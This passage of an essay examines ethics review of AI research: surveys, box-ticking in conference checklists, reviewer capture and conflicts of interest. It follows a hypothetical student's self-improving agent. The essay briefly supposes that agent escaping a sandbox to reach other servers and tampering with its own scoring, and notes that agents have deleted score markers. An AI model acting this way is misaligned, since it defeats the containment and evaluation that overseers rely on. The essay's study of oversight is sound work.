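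In the survey, 373 people answered a question about whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm. This was defined as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethics of publishing. The discussion had to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be able to change a real decision, such as whether to publish part of the work. Of those who answered, 59% agreed (20% "strongly" and 39% only "somewhat"), 33% disagreed, and the rest did not know. Researchers who knew more about AI safety, or wanted it to have a higher priority, were more supportive.

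This does not show support for ethics committees, because the reviewers in the question could all be the authors' own colleagues and would meet after the experiment was over. A review at that stage could stop the student from publishing a version with a hidden flaw, but it would be too late to stop an agent from reaching someone else's server. Respondents might have felt differently about needing permission before they began.

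The survey also asked how openly researchers should share different parts of their work, which bears on what the student releases. While 84% of respondents thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% said this of the trained model. A committee could therefore have let the student publish the method but hold back the final agent without going against the views of most of these researchers. However, the student's agent is mostly code rather than a trained model, and respondents were slightly more in favor of sharing code.

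The survey is best read as a record of what researchers thought in 2019, when the dispute about publication was over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI was releasing in stages for fear of misuse, and AI systems could not yet rewrite their own software in any useful way. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to be academics (80% compared with 68%), and their work was cited less on average.

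### Which complaints other evidence supports

Researchers have reasons to be unfair to ethics committees. A delay can make them miss a conference deadline and a refusal can prevent a paper, while a lenient committee does them no harm unless something goes wrong. Their complaints are more believable when people without those interests share them.

The complaint about expertise has the best support of this kind. Participants in the Oxford workshop, including committee members, and the Tanzanian interviewees described the same gap. People who run committees have little reason to exaggerate their own ignorance. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) notes that USENIX Security also warns authors that boards are not expected to understand security research well. But security researchers run that conference, so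 the warning repeats their complaint rather than independently supporting it. No one in these sources tested a committee by giving it a technical design with known faults and counting how many it found.

US records of review times support the complaint about delay. Full reviews of the cystic fibrosis study took 82 days on average, close to the interviewee's three months. That time was not necessarily wasted, since a slow review may also be a careful one, but a long wait gives applicants a reason to avoid review. A student who expects to wait three months for permission to run a two-week experiment may be tempted to describe it as ordinary software testing that no committee needs to see.

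The view that boards prompt little serious thought has less support. Recordings of American board meetings give mixed evidence. When applications left gaps, boards usually asked about reducing the risks but often did not address whether the benefits justified them. These were medical boards reviewing the kind of research they know best. Boards that know little about computing, which the interviewees were describing, could do worse.

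The interviewees' favourable remarks also deserve some weight, because they came from people with reasons to complain. If a researcher who resents a three-month wait still says the board asked a useful question, it probably did. Nobody has counted how often boards ask useful questions, or compared those questions with what a colleague would have pointed out informally.

Researchers can often see technical errors that a committee would miss, but they do not always look for them. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite earlier research finding that computer scientists rarely consider the unintended consequences of their work. Cranor and colleagues recommend that researchers use formal review wherever they qualify for it and take responsibility for problems it misses, since as experts they may be the first to notice them. The student probably knows, or could find out in an afternoon, which machines the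 agent's account can access and what happens if it tries to reach a blocked address. A committee could ask for both answers in writing, along with the test that produced them, so that a specialist could check the test without relying on the student's opinion that the experiment is safe.

Most studies of ethics review have asked either committees or applicants about it, so it is hard to tell whether the two groups would describe the same review alike. *Pushing the Limits* (2026), which proposes that British universities consider environmental damage when they review computing research, describes plans to survey both the people who review applications and researchers who use large amounts of computing power. If both groups described the same applications, their answers could show whether a committee had missed a risk or the applicant had never mentioned it.

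## When review becomes box-ticking

Researchers can answer every question on a committee's form and still reveal very little about the experiment. This is the usual result of box-ticking, and it can happen without anyone being dishonest or especially lazy.

### How a duty turns into a form

Suppose a university decides that its researchers must consider the risks their work poses to outsiders. The duty is sensible but vague, and nobody can see whether a researcher has considered those risks. So the university adds a question to its ethics form: "Could this project harm anyone other than its participants, and how will you prevent this?" Administrators can file the answer and show it to an inspector. Before long, the university treats a completed form as proof that the applicant has considered the risks.

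Applicants learn which answers pass. A doctoral student will probably ask a colleague for a form approved last year and copy whatever fits. The committee, which may have forty minutes for the whole study, recognises wording it has accepted many times and moves to the next heading. Both have reasonably saved time, but the form now shows mainly that the applicant knows what the committee expects to read.

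Sociologists have described parts of this process in American boards. Carol Heimer and JuLeigh Petty, quoted in Klein's *Sociologists on IRBs* (2011), claim that boards "substitute bureaucratic ethics for professional ethics", meaning that following a procedure replaces the judgement a profession expects of its members. They think this happens partly because ethics depends so much on context, which makes it far harder to regulate than science.

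Sarah Babb's book *Regulating Human Research* (2020) explains why universities want the paperwork. According to *Outsourcing Ethics*, a review of the book by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), the federal office that oversees boards has only a handful of staff, but its penalties are serious enough that universities rely on "compliance bureaucracies", most importantly their own administrative staff, in the hope of a clean audit. The AAUP points out that Babb uses "bureaucracy" in Max Weber's sense of a rational and efficient organisation, not as an insult. In her *Introduction for Regulating Human Research* she also separates ethics from regulation. Ethics involves questions such as whether a small risk of serious harm is worse than a large risk of minor harm, while regulations require some actions and prohibit others. An auditor can easily check whether a board followed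 the regulations, but not whether it weighed the risks well.

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued more broadly in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot inspect an organisation's work directly, so they inspect its systems for checking itself. In his account, organisations respond by making their work easier to audit, which does not necessarily make it better.

These arguments explain how box-ticking could arise but not how common it is. University ethics forms are mostly confidential, so the best documents to count come from AI conferences, which publish the statements and checklists that authors must submit with their papers. Authors complete these after their experiments, so the counts show how researchers respond to compulsory questions about risk, but only indirectly how university committees would treat the answers.

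### What 1,898 impact statements contained

In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement on their paper's possible effects on society, good and bad. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) warned that authors might see ethics as a tick-box exercise added at the end. They thought very prescriptive guidance could produce standard text, while too little could produce poor statements.

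They described an earlier case in which a British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list any environmental, health or societal risks of their projects. Very few applicants mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. In interviews, applicants said they had no guidance on how to assess wider effects and felt out of their depth. Those who went further had brought in specialists from other fields. So a thin answer does not always mean the applicant made no effort. People write about the risks they know how to describe. The student, for example, might describe data storage carefully but not mention the agent's internet access.

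*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS published in 2020. The average length was 169 words. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers in effect opted out. The researchers treated any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand, so a long statement would have counted even if it was empty.

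The opt-outs are weak evidence of box-ticking, because the conference had told researchers they could write "not applicable" for very theoretical work. About 25% of theory papers opted out, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning, which is roughly what honest answers would look like. The time researchers spent is more worrying. Ashurst and colleagues cite a small survey in which the vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one.

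Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, closely read a random sample of 300 statements. The most common theme they counted was efficiency (30%), which authors mostly presented as a technical merit. Bias came next (24%), then robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Effects on jobs appeared in only 6%. Some authors listed benefits at length and added a line at the end about possible misuse. Others repeated a sentence the conference had offered, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", without giving a reason. The organisers had meant the sentence to spare theorists a pointless task, but other authors could also use it to meet the requirement.

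The requirement did have some effect. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite earlier research finding that influential machine learning papers hardly ever discussed benefits or harms to society openly, whereas the 2020 statements, taken together, did. In 64% of the sample, authors mentioned who might be affected. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers also sent 13 papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference then rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic data.

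### From a paragraph to a tick

In 2021 the conference replaced the statement with a checklist, on which authors reported whether they had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. The conference allowed an extra page, but Ashurst and colleagues note that authors could fill it with something else.

Authors can answer the current version, reprinted in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), with "yes", "no" or "N/A". "N/A" means that the work has no impact on society, and authors who choose "no" or "N/A" should explain why. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), which tests whether AI can verify scientific research, answers "NA" because its authors saw no negative impact. But a tool that could verify research would surely have a positive impact, so "NA" was the wrong answer by the checklist's definition. The mistake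 is harmless here, but it shows that authors can answer the question without giving it much attention.

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that checklists like this lead researchers to see ethics statements as bureaucracy. It recommends collecting a written statement earlier, when authors register their abstracts, so that it isn't an afterthought.

A short dismissal can also be correct. In a trial at NeurIPS in 2024, a language model checked authors' checklist answers against their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reports that the model rated many of the "not applicable" answers about risks and human subjects as appropriate, probably because the papers had no human subjects and no clear wider risks. This is reassuring for ordinary work, but the model could only assess risks it could recognise from a paper, so its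 approval would mean less if the authors had left out a danger.

*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) found more carelessness in 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, a leading language-processing conference. By the paper's count, 53% of authors dismissed the question of whether they had discussed any potential risks of their work. When main-track authors answered "no" to a question and had to explain why, about 45% left the space empty or wrote ten words or fewer. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists (15.5%), authors also contradicted themselves, for example by denying that they had used or created any data or software and then saying that they had documented it. The abstract, however, gives a figure of 6% for all checklists.

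Word counts are a crude test of quality. A four-word answer such as "We release no data" may be all that a reviewer needs. Answering "no" to the question about risks means only that the paper does not discuss them, not that none exist. But Jinnath and Zhao also found that some authors who answered "yes" referred reviewers to a section that covered only technical details. A reviewer would have to read that section to notice, which takes much longer than checking for a tick.

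Authors may also have a reason to tick "yes" whether or not it is true. Jinnath and Zhao cite an analysis of 10,405 submissions with an earlier checklist, in which papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. This may be because careful researchers do more of what the checklist asks and also write better papers. But some authors gave the same answer to every question, which is hard to explain by carefulness.

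There seems to be no published count of how often authors use standard text in their ICML impact statements. Such a count would have to test the statements against ICML's rules. In *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work and to discuss them thoughtfully. The 2025 version, *Publication Ethics*, made some allowance for risks from general-purpose methods, a label that the student could easily apply to a coding agent. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reprints the conference's review form, on which a reviewer who is satisfied with the discussion of societal impact enters only "yes", while a dissatisfied reviewer has to write suggestions, so approval is the quickest answer.

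### Almost everyone complies

The clearest evidence that a mandate can change what authors write comes from the language-processing conferences ACL and EMNLP, which since late 2022 have required every accepted paper to include a section on its limitations. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, analysed these sections in 16,067 papers from 2020 to 2025. Before the rule, fewer than 10% of papers had one. Afterwards, only 95 of 15,944 papers (0.60%) lacked a dedicated section, and 50 of those discussed their limitations elsewhere. At EMNLP 2025, every paper complied.

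As a way of getting researchers to disclose something, this was a great success. The effect on the content is less clear. At EMNLP in 2020, the average section had 201 words and mentioned 1.90 kinds of limitation, which gives each kind about

201 / 1.90 = 106 words

By 2025 the averages were 176 words and 3.02 kinds, or

176 / 3.02 = 58 words

Authors were listing more limitations but writing about half as much on each. The shorter entries might be more efficient. The early sections also came from the few authors who volunteered them, and those authors were probably unusually thoughtful. Some of the increase in kinds of limitation could come from the method, because a language model sorted the text into categories and the list of limitations grew from 18 to 40 during the study.

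The share of sections that mentioned limited scope rose from about 30% in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. Typically, researchers say that they tested only certain models and that their findings may not apply to larger ones. Such statements are often true and useful, but almost any paper could include them. Thaeprasit and colleagues don't claim that the mandate caused the rise, since large language models spread through the field at the same time.

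They also compared research areas and found that about 97% of the combinations of area and limitation did not differ significantly from the average for the field. They describe this as uniformity, the pattern copying would produce. However, many combinations are rare, and a strict statistical test will miss real differences when there are few cases. Some areas did stand out, such as human-centred language processing, where papers mentioned societal and ethical risks nearly six times as often as expected.

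The wording of limitations sections gives slightly more reason to suspect box-ticking. In 2025, 90 papers (1.4%) had a limitations section that stated no limitation, and some of these sections only described plans for future work. Strong results also made up 17.5% of the remarks other than limitations that came just before a limitation, compared with the 11.8% expected by chance. Authors might put them there to soften bad news or to give context. The mandate clearly produced disclosure, but these counts cannot show whether it made researchers think harder about what was wrong with their work.

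### What happens when the reviewers leave

A better test of whether review changes research is what authors do after someone objects. At the machine learning conference ICLR, reviewers can flag a paper for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later appeared in public again. They compared the two versions of each paper.

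| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly a change of wording | 153 | 34% |
| Change to the methods, the procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Only three of the 25 authors approached for interviews agreed, and one called peer review "really about an editorial process".

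These figures may make ethics flags look less effective than they are. They leave out papers that ICLR accepted and projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. Some flags may also have been mistaken, in which case researchers were right to change nothing. The changes they did make were often substantial, such as adding safety evaluations, obtaining consent or removing personal identifiers.

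A university committee has more power than a conference because it can stop an experiment from starting. But its power weakens once it has approved the application, unless it checks what the researcher does next. A student could promise daily inspections to get approval, then stop doing them after three days.

### Four answers that would pass

If the student's application went through box-ticking, it might contain the answers below. All four could be true.

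| Question on the form | The student's answer | What the committee would not learn |
|---|---|---|
| How will you contain the system? | "The agent will run in a sandbox on the university's cluster." | The sandbox has an open internet connection, and the agent's account may be able to read other groups' files. |
| How will you make sure the results are valid? | "We will score every version on a recognised public benchmark." | There is no hidden test, so the agent may be able to raise its score by tampering with the scoring. |
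| Could your outputs cause harm after publication? | "We will release the code for research use under a standard licence." | Nobody will inspect the best version for flaws that the score does not measure. |
| How will you monitor the project? | "The researcher will monitor the run, which will last two weeks." | Nobody has decided what would stop the run early, who will watch it at the weekend, or which version to fall back on. |

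A committee would find it hard to object, because each answer addresses the question and names a recognised precaution. But a student with a well-designed experiment could write the same four sentences, and the committee could not tell the two applications apart, however carefully it read them.

Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, give a proof of how much this matters. They consider updates to AI agents that come in pairs, one safe and one harmful, with identical records. Suppose a reviewer who sees only the record approves with probability p, refuses with probability q, and declines to decide with probability r. These probabilities must be the same for both updates. The reviewer is wrong about the harmful one with probability p and wrong about the safe one with probability q. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of the two is at least

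(1 − r) / 2

A reviewer who declines to decide 20% of the time will therefore be wrong about one of the two at least 40% of the time. Reading more carefully cannot lower that error rate, because the record does not contain the information needed.

Behera and Payal then built 272 such pairs in simulation. Nine different decision rules each treated both members of every pair identically, as the proof requires. A monitor given fresh data on what happened after the update could tell all the pairs apart after 20,000 attempted observations. In further tests, however, it often remained undecided when the harm fell on a rare group or was close to the permitted limit. Because the pairs were designed to be indistinguishable to these rules, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

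If only one in a hundred applications with those four answers hides a serious danger, a committee that approves them all will be right 99% of the time. For most computing research, the routine answer is correct and a long investigation would waste time. But the committee's good record would be due to the low rate of danger, because its form would not have helped identify the one bad case.

### Known hazards and new ones

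Checklists work best when people already know what tends to go wrong, which is why surgeons and pilots use them. An operating team knows that surgeons have sometimes operated on the wrong side of a patient, so someone can ask which side is correct and check in seconds.

Research has hazards of this kind too. Papers often leave out details that other researchers need to repeat an experiment. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found signs that language-processing papers included more of these details after conferences introduced a checklist, although progress may then have stalled. About 77% of the reviewers who gave feedback at two conferences in 2021 found that checklist at least somewhat useful. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that the NeurIPS checklist led many more authors to disclose what they paid crowdworkers. Checklists could help ethics committees in the same way. A one-line reminder,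 for example, might have helped the American medical boards that so often failed to raise safety monitoring.

In all these cases, somebody could write a specific question in advance and recognise a wrong answer fairly easily. Reviewers can't count on having such a question for a new hazard. Before researchers saw an agent delete the markers that its score depended on, few people would have thought to put "Can the agent alter its own scoring?" on a form. The NeurIPS guidance's examples of harm include disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions and loss of privacy, which are mostly problems with how people use a finished system. The guidance also suggests monitoring how a system learns from feedback over time, which is close to what the student's experiment needs, but only as a possible remedy for harms that researchers have already identified.

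A committee can add a question to its form each time a report of an accident or near miss reveals a new hazard. The form will still lag behind if agents change faster than the committee revises it. A long form may also mislead applicants and committee members into thinking that it covers every hazard.

Asking for test results instead of assurances would make copying harder, but it only works for hazards that someone has thought of. Asking what else could go wrong covers the rest, though the student could answer "nothing". The committee would then need a member or adviser who knows enough to challenge that answer.

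## Capture by applicants, funders and the university itself

Anyone at a university who knows enough about self-improving agents to challenge the student's answers probably works in the student's own department. That person may have written papers with the student's supervisor or be competing for the same grant. A committee that seeks expert advice may therefore get it from someone with a conflict of interest.

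A committee is captured when its decisions serve the applicants or the university, and a conflict of interest is only a reason to suspect this. Members might go easy on close colleagues or favour firms that pay them. A commercial board might want to please the applicants who pay for its reviews, and a university might press its committee to protect the university's income or reputation.

A committee may approve an application too easily because it doesn't understand it, so a lenient decision alone doesn't show capture. Mistakes made from ignorance should be about equally common whoever applies, while capture should lead to mistakes that serve the interests of an applicant, a funder or the university. The table lists observations that would distinguish the two.

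| Suspected cause | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Members judge close colleagues | They approve a colleague's application more readily than strangers approve the same application |
| A firm pays members | Paid members vote for the firm's studies more often than unpaid members of the same committee |
| Applicants pay a commercial board | Commercial boards approve a deliberately flawed application more often than university boards |
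| The university protects its income | Among equally risky studies, those with larger grants are more likely to pass |
| The university protects its reputation | Among equally risky studies, the embarrassing ones are more likely to fail |

Even these comparisons need some care, because a member might readily approve a colleague's study knowing from experience that the colleague is careful, which is useful information rather than favouritism. But most researchers have not made such comparisons, and have instead counted members' ties or asked members what they have noticed.

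### Members with ties to industry

Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues surveyed ethics board members at the 115 most research-intensive American medical schools and teaching hospitals in 2005, and repeated the survey in 2014. They asked about members' paid work for life science companies, such as drug makers, whether the payment went to the member or the member's institution. The journal's summary, *Study suggests progress in reporting, management of IRB conflicts of interest* (2015), gives results for 439 members in 2005 and 493 in 2014.

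| Members who | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Had any industry relationship | 37.2% | 32.1% |
| Felt that another member had presented a study in a biased way because of an industry tie | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| Felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study they thought was not ready | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| Always disclosed their industry ties (members with conflicts only) | 54.9% | 80.0% |
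| Voted on a study despite having a conflict (members with conflicts only) | 35.2% | 24.9% |

The changes in the first and last rows were not statistically significant. The last row is also easy to misread as saying that a quarter of all members voted when they should not have. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for the US Congress, the figure covers only members who reported having a conflict. If every member with an industry tie had faced a conflict, the share of all members who voted despite one would be

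0.321 × 0.249 = 0.080

or 8%. The true share is probably lower, because some members work for companies whose studies never come before their board.

These surveys show that ties were common and that some members broke the rules, but they don't show that the ties changed any decision. The trade outlet ITN reported that 85.5% of members in the first survey believed industry ties did not inappropriately affect decisions. Members know their own boards well, but they may not notice a bias they share. Campbell told ITN that finding out whether ties affected the quality of studies would take a different method, such as examining past cases where something went wrong to see whether a relationship had played a part.

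That method would need a comparison group. Suppose a board has ten members, each with an independent 32.1% chance of having an industry tie. The probability that at least one of them has a tie is

1 − (1 − 0.321)^10 = 0.98

An investigator would nearly always find a board member with an industry tie, whether or not the board had made a mistake. Comparing how members with and without ties voted on the same applications would be a much better way to learn whether ties influence votes.

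### Who pays AI researchers

For a university's AI specialists, the relevant firms are mostly technology companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares these companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and counts 14 companies as "Big Tech", including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The New Statesman (2021) reported the paper's best-known finding, that 58% of the AI ethics faculty surveyed in North America were looking to these companies for money. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites another, that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for Big Tech or received funding or an award from it. That majority could include people whose only tie was a small prize fifteen years ago, which few people would consider a conflict of interest today.

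Abdalla and Abdalla argue that industry money distorts research whatever the funder intends. They do not claim that the companies intend to influence universities, but they point out that the tobacco companies' intentions became known only through litigation. A funder can distort research without changing any researcher's mind, by choosing whom to pay. The lawyers who controlled the tobacco industry's research fund refused to support proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. If AI companies chose in a similar way, the specialists with the largest laboratories might already be the ones least worried about the companies' products, and a committee looking for a prominent adviser would probably find one of them. However, the tobacco evidence concerns which research gets done, and does not show how funded researchers behave when they review somebody else's experiment.

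Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) provide more recent funding data in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. They examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and identified funders mostly from the acknowledgements. The share of papers with industry funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public or non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers and industry about a tenth. Gnewuch and colleagues treat these figures as a lower bound because acknowledgements may leave funding out. The data also exclude NeurIPS, which their database did not cover.

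A tenth of papers may seem hard to reconcile with more than half of researchers. But a researcher writes many papers, and one funded paper is enough to create a tie. If each paper independently had a 10% chance of industry funding, the chance that a researcher with ten papers had at least one funded paper would be

1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65

The real figure is probably lower, because companies tend to fund the same people repeatedly. Even so, the calculation shows that most of a committee's possible advisers could easily have had some industry money, although industry pays for only a small part of the field's work.

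The committee should care most about current ties to a company with a stake in the application. The student's agent will probably run on a commercial language model, and the company that sells it might also give the adviser's laboratory free computing credits. But the company has little to gain from one doctoral project, whereas a drug company needs its trials approved before it can sell the drug. Company money is probably a weaker source of bias here than the adviser's friendship with the supervisor.

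Committees can't rely on researchers to disclose these ties unprompted. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that a 2024 article on AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom did not disclose their affiliations with for-profit companies. The five included co-founders of companies that future AI regulation might affect. A committee member could find many ties like these with an internet search.

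### Boards that applicants pay

American universities can send studies to outside boards for review. GAO cites an accrediting body's figures that in 2021 about 46% of accredited organisations with their own boards sent more than a tenth of their studies to an outside board. Some outside boards belong to other universities, but many are commercial and charge for their reviews.

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), testimony to Congress, describes an undercover test of commercial ethics boards. GAO investigators invented a medical device company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. They sent a trial plan to three boards, which they chose because their initial paperwork was less burdensome than that of other boards.

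One board asked for a simpler consent form and then approved the trial unanimously, describing the device in its minutes as "probably very safe". The board had believed a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the device, although a quick search of the FDA's database would have found no record of this. The other two boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. A member of one called the trial the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

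All three boards in this test were commercial and only one approved the trial, so the test does not support the claim it is often cited for, that commercial boards approve whatever they are paid to review. The board that approved the trial may have wanted to please a client, or it may have been careless. GAO sent nothing to a university board, so the test cannot show whether commercial boards are worse. It also cannot provide a failure rate, because GAO tested only three boards and chose them for their light paperwork.

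The investigators also set up a fake board with only a mailbox for an office, and advertised "Fast Approval!". A real company sent it an application to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. Some applicants were evidently willing to consider a board they knew almost nothing about, which gives real boards a reason to compete on speed.

Commercial boards have grown since then. GAO calls them "independent", a category that can also include non-profit boards outside research institutions. They reviewed 25% of the research on investigational drugs in the FDA's data in 2012 and 48% in 2021, although the pandemic may have reduced the share that universities and hospitals reviewed in 2021. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, carried out about 92% of the independent boards' reviews in 2021. Their share of all the research in the data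 was therefore

0.48 × 0.92 = 0.44

or 44%. Most of the experts GAO interviewed worried that an emphasis on profit or speed might have made such boards pay less attention to harm. Three said that for-profit boards in particular might be more inclined to approve a study quickly to satisfy a client. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* (2026), a policy brief from an American philanthropy, also warns that private equity can create conflicts that affect reviews.

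But a quick review may still be careful. The experts also told GAO that independent boards often meet weekly or more, and can afford to pay their members and hire staff. To review the student's agent, a commercial board could also employ a machine learning specialist who has never met the supervisor. Holly Fernandez Lynch and Stephen Rosenfeld, whose proposal Penn Medicine describes, want to keep this independence from the university but remove the profit motive, by setting up non-profit boards outside research institutions.

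Federal inspections are unlikely to settle whether commercial boards are too lenient, because inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations, and regulators have still not adopted a measure of how well boards protect people. GAO reports that independent boards reviewed about half of FDA-regulated clinical research but made up less than 5% of the boards the FDA selected for inspection. Independent boards were only about 2% of all American boards, so the FDA may not have inspected them less often than others, but each one reviews far more studies. The FDA now plans to inspect independent boards at least once every five years.

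### The university's income and reputation

Campbell's survey offers some evidence that institutions press their boards to approve studies. In 2014, one board member in ten reported pressure from their institution or department to approve a study they thought was not ready, and in 2005 the share was nearly twice as high. The members may have been wrong about the studies, and the survey does not show whether they gave in, but they had no obvious reason to invent the pressure.

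Some conflicts of interest arise above the level of the committee. *Relationships Between Academic Medicine Leaders and Industry* reports that in 2017, 12 of the 19 largest drug and biotechnology companies had at least one director who also helped lead a non-profit academic medical centre. Federal rules bar board members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest, but do not require boards to manage the conflicts of the organisation they belong to. Even so, of the five boards GAO studied that belonged to universities, hospitals or similar institutions, four barred people who bring in research money from serving as members.

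Concern for reputation can also make a committee too strict. In *Reputational Risk, Academic Freedom and Research Ethics Review*, Hedgecoe (2015) uses two case studies to argue that British university committees can put their institution's reputation ahead of both academic freedom and the protection of participants. He describes committees restricting research that might embarrass the university, and managers using ethics review for internal discipline in high-profile cases. Two cases are enough to show that this happens, but not how often. In *Ethical committee frameworks and processes used to evaluate humanities research require reform*, Kasstan and Pearson (2024) report concerns, raised in a UK-wide consultation, about increasing risk aversion. Such concerns are hard to assess without seeing the applications, because a committee that seems timid to an applicant may have found a real problem.

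Some universities deal with part of this openly. According to the higher education site Wonkhe, particularly controversial proposals usually go to a research approval committee, which considers the university's legal obligations and appetite for risk. Ron Iphofen, a research ethics consultant quoted in Times Higher Education's *Will the infamous masturbation paper increase ethical oversight?*, disapproves of ethics boards taking on reputation management and corporate liability. Keeping legal and reputational decisions separate from ethics review seems sensible. A university may have good reasons to avoid a lawsuit, but if it refuses a study for that reason, it should say so rather than call the study unethical.

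The risk to a university's reputation is also a poor guide to danger. Suppose another student wants to test whether AI agents can pass the university's examinations. The experiment would be lawful and almost harmless, but the result could humiliate the university. Our student's agent, described on the form as "automated optimisation of research software", would attract no attention. A committee worried about headlines might block the examination study and approve the agent.

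The university's interests sometimes match the public's. The university has a selfish reason to insist on a good sandbox, because a victim could trace a break-in to its cluster. It has less reason to worry about a flaw in the published code that surfaces two years later in somebody else's software, because few people would connect the flaw with the university.

### Six specialists, four conflicts

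Suppose six people in the student's department know enough to assess a self-improving agent. One is the student's supervisor, one writes papers with the supervisor, one shares a grant with the supervisor, and one is building a rival agent. The other two have no such connection.

If the committee picked two advisers from the six at random, the chance that neither had a conflict would be

(2/6) × (1/5) = 1/15

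or about 7%. The conflicts would not all push the same way. The supervisor wants the thesis finished, and the co-author and the fellow grant-holder may gain from its results. The rival would benefit from a delay, and would also get an early look at the student's plans.

The obvious solution is to exclude all four, but this has a cost. Assume, as before, that each specialist independently has an even chance of noticing that the application mentions no hidden test set. The chance that at least one notices is

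1 − 0.5^6 = 0.98

with all six specialists, but only

1 − 0.5^2 = 0.75

with the two who have no conflict. The committee has gained independence, but its chance of missing the problem has risen from about 2% to 25%.

Of course, a specialist with a conflict may notice a problem and say nothing. Suppose that each of the four reports only half of what they notice, so that each has a 25% chance of raising the missing test set. The chance that nobody raises it is then

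0.5^2 × 0.75^4 = 0.08

A committee that asked all six specialists would still find the problem 92% of the time, compared with 75% if it asked only the two without conflicts. Even if the four with conflicts never reported anything, the figure would still be 75%. On these assumptions, the committee loses nothing by asking specialists with conflicts what could go wrong. Letting them vote is riskier, because the four could outvote the two.

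The committee could therefore ask all six for objections, have one of the two specialists without a conflict check the student's answers, and keep the other four out of the decision. American rules already allow something like this, since a member with a conflict may give the board information it requests but may not otherwise take part in the review.

The calculation is weak because it assumes that a specialist with a conflict can only stay silent. The co-author might assure the committee that the open internet connection is harmless and talk members out of a valid objection, and the rival might invent objections. A specialist without a conflict would have to check both the reassurances and the objections, preferably against a test of the sandbox rather than somebody's word.

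The two specialists without conflicts of interest are not completely independent either. They work with the other four every day, and next year those colleagues may advise on their own applications, so they may be reluctant to raise objections now. A declaration form that lists current grants and joint papers would not reveal this.

An adviser from another university would avoid the departmental ties, but in a small field that person could still be a competitor or be funded by the same company. If the committee also rejected everyone with industry funding, it would lose many of the people who know the newest models and might be left mostly with academics who are sceptical about self-improvement.

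### Recusal, outside members, publication and appeal

Boards usually guard against conflicts of interest through recusal, in which the conflicted member leaves the discussion and does not vote. This works only if members disclose their conflicts and then leave. Christine Vogeli and her colleagues found that many boards did not require members to disclose industry ties, the Harvard Gazette (2009) reported. Disclosure has since improved, but GAO notes that 32% of the members with conflicts in the 2014 survey did not always leave the room when the board considered the study concerned.

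Boards can also check for conflicts of interest themselves. One of the 11 boards GAO studied looked up its physician members in Open Payments, a public register of payments from drug and device companies. That register wouldn't list an AI company's payments to a computer scientist who advises it, so the student's committee would have to ask direct questions and search more widely. Some of GAO's experts said there was little evidence that managing conflicts in these ways leads to more ethical decisions. Abdalla and Abdalla go further than disclosure and favour ending or severely limiting researchers' commercial ties. That would be a cleaner solution, but hard to apply where the people with those ties have much of the expertise.

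Outside members have no career at the university to protect. American boards must have at least one, but GAO points out that they can vote on a study when that person is absent. Even when present, outside members may have little influence. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* (Eder, 2023) cites studies in which outside and nonscientist members at academic health centres felt ill prepared to contribute and not respected, and an observational study of one board whose members deferred to the professionals in the room. However, 28 nonscientists on the boards of the National Institutes of Health reported contributing actively and being listened to. An outside member who depends on the supervisor's co-author to explain what a sandbox does can hardly check it independently. The student's committee would benefit more from an outsider with technical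 knowledge.

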